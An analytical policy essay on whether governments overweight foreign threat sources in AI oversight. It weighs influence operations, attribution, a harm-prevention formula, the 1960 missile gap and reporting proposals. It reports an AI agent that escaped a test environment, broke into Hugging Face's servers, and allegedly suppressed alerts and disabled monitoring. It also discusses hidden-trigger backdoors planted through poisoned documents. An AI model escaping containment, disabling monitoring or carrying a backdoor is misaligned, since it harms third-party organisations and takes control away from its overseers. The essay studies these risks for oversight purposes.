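The influence operations depended less on AI. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. These reports give a rare inside view of an influence operation, but they are a poor measure of its success because the operatives had good reason to impress their bosses. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what the front center published was real research by Latin American employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

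The Russian operatives used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks. OpenAI rated their operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Iranian operators' social media comments got little attention, but one outlet that ran their articles had nearly two million Facebook followers. OpenAI concluded that both operations closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. Counting them as AI incidents is reasonable, but much of the harm might have happened without a chatbot.

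### How an extortionist became Chinese

Anthropic attributed the August 2025 extortion to "a cybercriminal" and named no country. The Japan Times (2025) called the attacker a hacker. Constantinescu (2025), in *Cybercriminals Exploit Anthropic's AI in Global Extortion Campaign*, described a cybercrime gang, although Anthropic had stressed that AI now lets a single operator do the work of a team.

In March 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, cited the case to show senators how AI could speed up cyberattacks. The published transcript, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), attributes the operation to "cyber actors" and mentions no nationality. Defense One's report on the same hearing, *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), called the operation "China-run".

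Nothing in Anthropic's account of the extortion points to China. The company's simulated version of the attacker's instruction file includes a request to communicate in Russian, but that is only weak evidence of where the attacker was. Defense One may have had another source, or Gabbard may have said more in response to senators' questions, which the transcript of her opening statement doesn't cover.

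A mix-up seems more likely. Anthropic's August report includes a separate case about a Chinese attacker, and the company published the Chinese espionage case three months later. Gabbard also called China the most capable competitor in AI shortly after mentioning the extortion. Whatever the cause, a researcher who relied on Defense One would move the case from "criminal" to "foreign state", which would leave no criminals among the five cases in the table.

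Anthropic was much firmer about who was behind the espionage. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) noted that the company had "high confidence" in blaming a Chinese state-sponsored group. But the company's 13-page report describes the attack step by step without explaining how investigators connected it to the Chinese state. Investigators have good reason not to tell attackers how they were traced, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust. In September 2026 Anthropic called the attack a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", though that may just be looser wording.

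OpenAI was more cautious. Antoniuk reported that the company did not attribute the Russian operation to a specific actor, though it saw signs of a link to a reported successor to the influence network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. OpenAI did not identify who was behind the Iranian operation. The accounts appeared to originate in Russia and Iran, and the operators wrote mostly in Russian and Persian. This is decent evidence of where they worked, but it doesn't show that the Russian or Iranian government directed them.

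Attribution is also getting harder. Investigators used to treat a complex, well-organized attack as a sign that a state was responsible. Anthropic reported in 2026 that this no longer works, because lone operators can now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Account records can also mislead. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, stole one victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Until somebody noticed the theft, their requests to the service would presumably have looked like the victim's.

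### Failures inside American companies

The immediate threat source in the Hugging Face attack was OpenAI's own AI system, which no outsider had told to attack. Boone (2026) recounts in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that an agent escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, then got into Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. OpenAI was arguably a threat source too, because it chose the tests and the safeguards.

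OpenAI announced this incident on July 21, but much less is known about others. By early October, the company had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity tied to its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). California sued in November. According to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company then refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The state also says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, a little public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

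OpenAI says it has been open, citing a detailed technical report, an independent report and its notices to affected organizations. It argues that California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. Both sides could be right, since a company can document one famous incident thoroughly and still withhold the full list. The state's allegations haven't been tested at trial, and some of the 80 losses of control may have been trivial.

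A report on Russian operatives makes a company's investigators look vigilant, while a report on its own runaway agents can become evidence in a lawsuit, so the company has a reason to treat the two kinds of incident differently. Boone writes that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited OpenAI's disclosure that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Punishing companies for hiding incidents may encourage disclosure, but using their disclosures against them may discourage it.

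State officials have said more in public about the Hugging Face break-in than the FBI. Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment two days after the announcement, which is normal for the FBI and doesn't show that it ignored the case. Official accounts can also be imprecise about what happened. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, announced that 15 states were demanding more information and described the model as one that OpenAI had "released". OpenAI was testing it internally, so a researcher who classified the incident from the press release would record a failure of internal deployment as a faulty product.

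California also alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI ignored obvious signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. According to Smalley, the state accuses the company of deliberately leaving out or removing safeguards during training and experiments, although the public versions of its models have them. Testers can have a legitimate reason to do this. CAISI, for example, also switches safeguards off to measure what a model can do. But it means that outsiders are least able to see the versions with the fewest protections.

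### Counting by threat source

Anthropic's August 2025 report lists ten case studies in its table of contents. One simple way to classify them is by the actor or crime in each case's title and section heading, giving priority to any country named.

| Threat source | Cases |
|---|---|
| Actor identified by a foreign country | 3 |
| Criminal | 6 |
| Unclear | 1 |
| Domestic developer, domestic agency or the AI system itself | 0 |

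Two of the three foreign cases are North Korean operations, and the third is by a "Chinese threat actor", a phrase that gives the attacker's country but not who they worked for. In one of the North Korean cases, workers used Claude to get and keep remote technology jobs under false pretenses, to raise money for the regime. That is both fraud and a state operation, so if cases that fit both categories were counted as criminal, the totals would be two foreign and seven criminal.

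The zeros reflect only the report's scope. Anthropic wrote it about people who misused Claude, so it was very unlikely to include a failure by Anthropic's own management. Combining every company's threat reports would produce a much larger table with zeros in the same places.

Counting cases and counting organizations also produce different rankings. Of the five cases described earlier, three were foreign operations, one was criminal and one came from an American developer's own agents. Counting organizations puts OpenAI's agents first, with more than 100 notified, compared with about 30 targeted by the Chinese spies and at least 17 by the extortionist. But a notified organization may have suffered little harm, while the extortionist stole medical records. Adding the ShinyHunters cases would put criminals far ahead, because one break-in at a software supplier exposed data from thousands of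 its customers.

A legal duty to report would make the record less dependent on what companies choose to disclose. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that, before releasing a frontier system, a developer write a "national security case" arguing that the system poses no unacceptable danger. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, whoever caused it, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

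The proposal covers only systems that the public can use, although Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal systems too. Under the proposal, Anthropic would probably have had to report the extortion within a day, but OpenAI would not have had to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, because the model was still in testing.

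## Whether the emphasis on foreign actors distorts threat models and oversight

Counting incidents, official statements or tested models can't show on its own that governments pay too much attention to foreign actors. For example, a government would be right to devote nine-tenths of its AI testing to Chinese models if nearly all the harm it could prevent came from them.

### A definition of distortion

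A government distorts its effort if shifting resources such as testers, money or investigators' time from one threat source to another would prevent more harm. An agency could warn about Beijing every week without distorting its effort, provided its staff worked on the problems where they could prevent the most harm.

The harm that an assessment prevents is roughly:

harm prevented = probability × harm × chance that the assessment changes the outcome × share that no other body covers

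The first two terms describe the size of the danger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a similar formula from national security, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. But even an enormous danger can be a poor use of a tester's time if nobody could act on the results or if another agency is already working on it, and the last two terms account for this.

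The table uses invented numbers, in arbitrary units of harm, for two ways a backdoor might end up in American software.

| | Probability | Harm | Chance of changing the outcome | Share nobody else covers | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state plants it | 0.10 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A domestic executive orders it | 0.05 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| The same, if another agency covers most such cases | 0.05 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

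In the first two rows, the foreign attack is twice as likely as the domestic backdoor and just as harmful. A testing team would still prevent more harm by looking for the backdoor, because the team has a better chance of stopping it and fewer other people are trying to. The third row changes only the share of the backdoor risk that nobody else covers, from 0.8 to 0.2, and this makes the foreign attack the better target.

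The result also reverses if the probability of the domestic case falls below about 1.9%. Nobody has a good estimate of how often executives will sabotage their own models, and reasonable people's estimates could easily differ by more than that. They could more easily agree on the last two terms by checking which agency is responsible for each danger and whether anyone acted on that agency's past findings.

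Governments should compare how much harm the next team would prevent, not the average per team. Suppose a second team on domestic backdoors would add only 0.1 to the chance of stopping one. It would prevent 0.4 units of harm, less than the 0.6 it could prevent by working on foreign attacks. The government should then move only one team from foreign attacks to domestic backdoors. Correcting a distorted allocation doesn't require giving every threat source an equal share.

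Some work also addresses more than one threat source. The Federation of American Scientists held workshops with more than 300 people and concluded that AI risk does not come from any single threat actor. A team that could detect both kinds of backdoor with one method, at the success rates in the first two rows, would prevent 2.2 units of harm, more than either specialized team.

### Arguments that the emphasis distorts

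Evaluators mostly find faults where they look. CAISI's tasks include looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems, so any backdoor it finds will probably be in a Chinese model. Officials could then cite that finding as a reason to keep looking there. A backdoor in an American model wouldn't change their minds if nobody had looked for it.

CAISI does test American models, though. According to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, many other leading developers have joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to tests before release. TRAINS, a government group that CAISI oversees, will evaluate the models, but *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that its tests will focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI would probably notice if a model could write attack code, whether the model was American or foreign, so the argument that a foreign focus distorts oversight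 is weak for that threat. The argument is much stronger for hidden backdoors and loss of control. Britain's AISI covers part of that gap by publishing tests of American models that act without permission, but it depends on the companies for access.

Rivalry may also lower the safety standard a model has to meet. Khlaaf and Myers West note that Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Governments have not agreed on such a limit for AI. Without one, a developer or ministry in a hurry can treat the danger of falling behind China as a reason to accept almost any other danger.

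In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect a race between the United States and China to weaken safety practices. They identify three dangers: a rival could win, the race could start a war, or humans could lose control of AI. A threat model that starts with China's ambitions covers the first danger and perhaps the second, but it can easily miss the third, which an American developer could cause by winning the race.

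The race with China might also be partly imaginary. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that leaders who wrongly believe they are in a close race may take risks that make a catastrophe more likely, and cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress in the past. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the real race to artificial general intelligence is mostly between American companies, and that many people who present it as a race with China stand to benefit from that framing.

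If that is right, foreign-adversary framing may do less damage than its critics think. Even if no official ever mentioned China, OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete with each other and be tempted to cut tests short. Competition from China is also real. Mahmood cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. To separate the two pressures, a researcher could compare how long American developers test a model just after a Chinese competitor releases one with how long they test just after an American competitor does.

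Another distortion occurs when an evaluator reports a fault that all models share as a foreign trait. Lohn (2026), a researcher at CSET, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that American studies had placed hidden triggers in models with just 250 documents. That method doesn't depend on the model being Chinese. The defense publication War on the Rocks warned that a model with such a trigger can pass leading safety benchmarks, citing the security firm Protect AI, which had found 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025. It then discussed companies that build on Chinese models, but the count wasn't limited to Chinese models, and a suspicious file is not necessarily a hidden trigger.

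Chinese officials can make the same mistake about American companies. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* reports that Chinese authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of security flaws that allegedly allowed American surveillance. Anthropic's models may well have such flaws, but any company that runs a model on its own servers could see what its users type, including a Chinese company with American customers.

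Evaluators can avoid this mistake by testing models from several countries in the same way, as CAISI did when it found DeepSeek's safeguards weaker than those of American models. Lohn also cited a CrowdStrike report that DeepSeek wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs, groups that Beijing treats as politically sensitive. For a fair comparison, evaluators would also test whether American models write worse code for groups that are unpopular in Washington.

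The last argument concerns internal deployment, which can lack a clearly responsible agency. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some role in governing frontier AI, including CAISI, the NSA and the Treasury. It says that the people who know most about testing models often lack the authority to give orders, and that those with authority often don't know how to evaluate a model. The intelligence agencies are the obvious agencies to handle a foreign attack, but it is less clear whom an employee should call about an American model misbehaving inside the company that built it.

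Foreign-adversary framing could widen this gap by changing how officials see developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed framework for self-improving AI, observes that the framework moves AI policy from consumer protection and competition to national security. Leading companies then become, in the commentary's words, "indispensable partners rather than regulated parties". An official who needs a company's help against China may be slower to inspect its laboratory.

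But the EU's AI Act has a similar gap, and its legislators weren't preoccupied with China. They probably left it to avoid burdening researchers. Foreign-adversary framing may make the American gap harder to close, but it is unlikely to be the only cause.

### Arguments for the emphasis

States are the most capable attackers. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that they may be able to steal a model's weights despite strict security. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first in importance. Gekker and colleagues argue that private laboratories can't defend against such attackers alone, which is a good reason for governments to concentrate on threats from states.

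Some of these researchers work for companies that sell AI security, and they disclose this conflict of interest. The experts were also ranking priorities for security, which is mostly about attackers, so the result can't show how they would rank foreign spies against a dishonest chief executive. In the formula, a state's skill raises the probability and the harm, but it lowers the chance that an assessment changes the outcome, since a spy service that can defeat strict security may also defeat whatever the assessors recommend.

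Gekker and colleagues' second ranking, by cost-effectiveness, is closer to what the formula measures. A shared library of security advice ranked first, and research on how an AI system might attack the computers it runs on ranked fifth. So even a group that ranked hostile states first in importance judged some work on threats from AI itself to be cost-effective.

Another argument for the emphasis on foreign actors is that most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and if an evaluation finds a danger after release, nobody can withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. The Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* argues that governments need their own ability to evaluate such models before anyone deploys them, and must find out what dangerous enemies could do with frontier AI.

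An American open-weight model can't be recalled after release either. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) points out that the Trump administration favors open models as long as American companies provide them. Permanence is a reason to test open-weight models from every country, with extra attention to China for as long as it makes the best ones. It also limits what a test can achieve. If CAISI found that a Chinese open-weight model could help build a weapon, it could warn defenders and companies that use the model, but it couldn't stop the release. If it found the same ability in an unreleased American model, the developer could hold the model back. An hour of testing might therefore prevent more harm if spent on the unreleased American model, even if the Chinese model were more dangerous.

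Governments can also question domestic and allied developers directly, but running a Chinese model may be the only way to learn about it. On this view, a sensible agency would use its laboratory where it has no better source of information, so most of its public tests should be expected to cover Chinese models.

Questioning a developer works only if it knows the answer and is willing to give it. Just Security notes that OpenAI and Anthropic learned only days or weeks later that their models had broken out and attacked other organizations. An official who had called before then would have received an honest but wrong answer. An executive who had secretly ordered a backdoor would have lied. Questions are a good substitute for tests when a company already knows about an ordinary mistake, but a poor one in the cases that should worry governments most.

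Finally, fear of rivals motivates funding for tests and security that also reduce domestic risk. Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* describes how the Trump administration dismantled Biden's arrangements, then rebuilt a version of early model testing under national security pressure. Officials who had no interest in "AI safety" were willing to fund protection against attackers, and the tests are useful whatever the motive. Gekker and colleagues recommend tamper-resistant hardware to protect model weights from thieves, and this hardware might also stop a disgruntled employee from taking them or a misaligned model from copying itself elsewhere.

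But the benefits extend only as far as the two problems overlap. Tamper-resistant hardware doesn't protect against a chief executive who has the authority to unlock it. Tests for cyber capabilities don't reveal whether a model is secretly loyal to someone. Security funding may also come with secrecy, as with the classified cyber benchmark. And fear of China can increase funding for both faster development and better tests. If that fear leads a developer to build a dangerous model a year earlier, some extra testing may not make up for it.

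Supporters of the emphasis on foreign actors make their strongest case for protecting model weights and testing Chinese open-weight models. Their arguments give much less support to excluding American models from the search for backdoors, because even if a Chinese attack is likely, it doesn't follow that anyone else is checking American models for backdoors.

### The missile gap

American officials badly misjudged a foreign rival's technology around 1960. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. That October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe the Soviets were building ICBMs much faster than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960.

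The intelligence agencies had little evidence to work from, and in August 1960 they admitted in the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* that they could not positively identify any operational launch site apart from the known test range. They reasoned instead from what Soviet planners would probably want and how quickly Soviet factories could work. They arrived at three possible missile programs and disagreed about which was closest to the truth.

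| Soviet ICBM strength | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | About 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | Between the other two | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | About 50 | 200 |
| Revised estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| Later finding, October 1963 | 4 first-generation launchers at one complex | 105–120 (in October) |

The 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history, and count missiles, while the other figures count launchers. The last row comes from the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) and leaves out launchers at the test range. By that count, the Air Force had overestimated Soviet strength in mid-1961 by a factor of about 50, and even the Army and Navy had overestimated it by a factor of about 12, when the gap actually favored the United States.

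Bird and Bird blame the overestimates of Soviet missiles on Soviet secrecy, Khrushchev's boasts, poor intelligence and self-interest. The highest figures came from the Air Force, which stood to gain a larger budget from a larger Soviet threat. The services with the lowest figures were competing for the same money, so their more accurate estimates don't prove they were less biased. But the Army made a good point about method when it complained that the other agencies were dismissing "negative indications", meaning evidence that missiles were absent, and that this led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

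Bird and Bird explain that the agencies had to prove that the Soviets had not deployed missiles widely, and could do so only by photographing every place where a launch site might be. AI evaluators face a similar difficulty. To show that a model has no hidden trigger, they would have to rule out every phrase that might act as one. In both cases, someone who expects the worst can always say that the danger is in the part nobody has checked.

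Better information ended the dispute, rather than a better argument about Soviet intentions. In August 1960 the first successful American spy satellite produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. In 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Even then, the agencies took time to agree. According to a 1961 document published by the State Department, their estimates for the middle of that year ranged from "a few" to 125.

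The comparison with AI has limits. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike missiles, is hard to count, and that measurements of its abilities are often unreliable. But some AI models are easier to test. Americans couldn't test Soviet missiles in 1960, while anyone with enough computers can download Kimi K3 and test it. This should make it harder to exaggerate the abilities of public Chinese models, but it doesn't help with models that a company or army keeps secret.

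The missile gap was also a mistake about the size of one foreign threat. The FBI's representative abstained from the estimates because Soviet missiles were outside his jurisdiction, and nobody was choosing between testing Soviet missiles and testing American ones. The episode is therefore decent evidence that secrecy and self-interest can inflate estimates of a foreign threat, but weak evidence that this causes governments to neglect a domestic one.

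The Soviet threat was also real. In the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies sharply cut their ICBM estimate but were even more confident that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. Americans had correctly judged Soviet missiles to be dangerous but misjudged which ones were and whom they could hit. A government could make a similar mistake with AI by watching for a sudden Chinese breakthrough while cheap, mediocre Chinese models spread through its software.

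The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* found that US intelligence agencies underestimated the number of Soviet ICBM launchers in the 1960s by about as much as they had overestimated it in the 1950s. The later error was much smaller as a percentage because the Soviets had many more launchers by then. Someone who discounts every warning about China because of the missile gap could easily underestimate China in the same way.

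### What would change in oversight

If the emphasis on foreign actors distorts assessments, the most direct remedy is to test all models the same way, whatever their origin. Just Security proposes testing every sufficiently capable model for cyber risks, biological weapons and loss of control, before and after release. Companies could offer a model in the United States only if it passed, and regulators could withdraw it if they later found a dangerous flaw. Just Security argues that a rule treating Chinese open-weight models as too risky and American ones as safe would be disguised protectionism.

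Several bodies could do the testing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested an industry organization overseen by a government regulator and modeled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. The proposed Great American AI Act would have CAISI run a network of approved auditors. An article in Just Security ultimately favors a neutral international agency that would test American and Chinese models to the same standard. An industry body could probably hire experts quickly, but it would depend on the companies it judged. An international agency would be more credible in Beijing, but neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to show it the most sensitive results.

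Equal tests would not be enough to find the backdoor that an American executive ordered, because Just Security's three risks don't include backdoors. Equal tests would also be hard to enforce against a Chinese model that people can download from abroad. A regulator could stop Amazon or Microsoft from hosting the model, but not a hacker from running it at home. Identical tests can still be unfair if testers run one model with its safeguards on and another with them off. Testers should run each model both ways where they can, and publish both results.

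If the emphasis is justified, governments should keep concentrating on China but get better information. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that a government project monitor the electricity used by Chinese data centers, the smuggling of chips and the work of leading Chinese researchers. Such monitoring is the closest equivalent to the satellites of 1960. It would also be useful if the critics are right, since it might show that China is further behind than officials fear, or isn't racing at all. Remler wants the government to gather evidence on the risks of Chinese models while taking direct action to weaken their developers. Critics could support gathering the evidence without supporting action against the developers.

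Random checks would help to settle which view is correct. An evaluator could pick American and Chinese models at random and search them equally hard for the same faults. The samples would need to be large, though. Suppose testers checked 50 randomly chosen American models and found no backdoors. If 6% of all American models had one, there would still be about a 5% chance of that result (0.94^50), even with a test that never missed. Real tests miss many backdoors, so a clean result would be informative but would rule out only a common problem.

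Governments could also publish an annual table of the six threat sources, listing for each the body responsible, roughly how many people work on it, when that body last completed an assessment, and who has authority to act on the findings. A legislator could then see whether the row for domestic developers was empty. Officials who believe that agencies divide this work among themselves should welcome the table, because it would let them show that another agency covers what CAISI leaves out. Agencies with secret budgets would only need to give a range, such as "10 to 50 staff".

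The same list could include two questions that the Federation of American Scientists recommends asking about any AI policy: what evidence would challenge the risk it focuses on, and whether that evidence is likely to arrive in time to change course. An agency that focuses on Chinese backdoors might answer that it would move staff to examining American models if two years of serious searching found nothing. That commitment would have to allow for how hard backdoors are to find, but Congress could check whether the agency kept it.

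A foreign spy or a dishonest executive could learn from the published list where nobody was looking. The agencies could give Congress the full version immediately and delay the public one for a few months while they filled the worst gaps.
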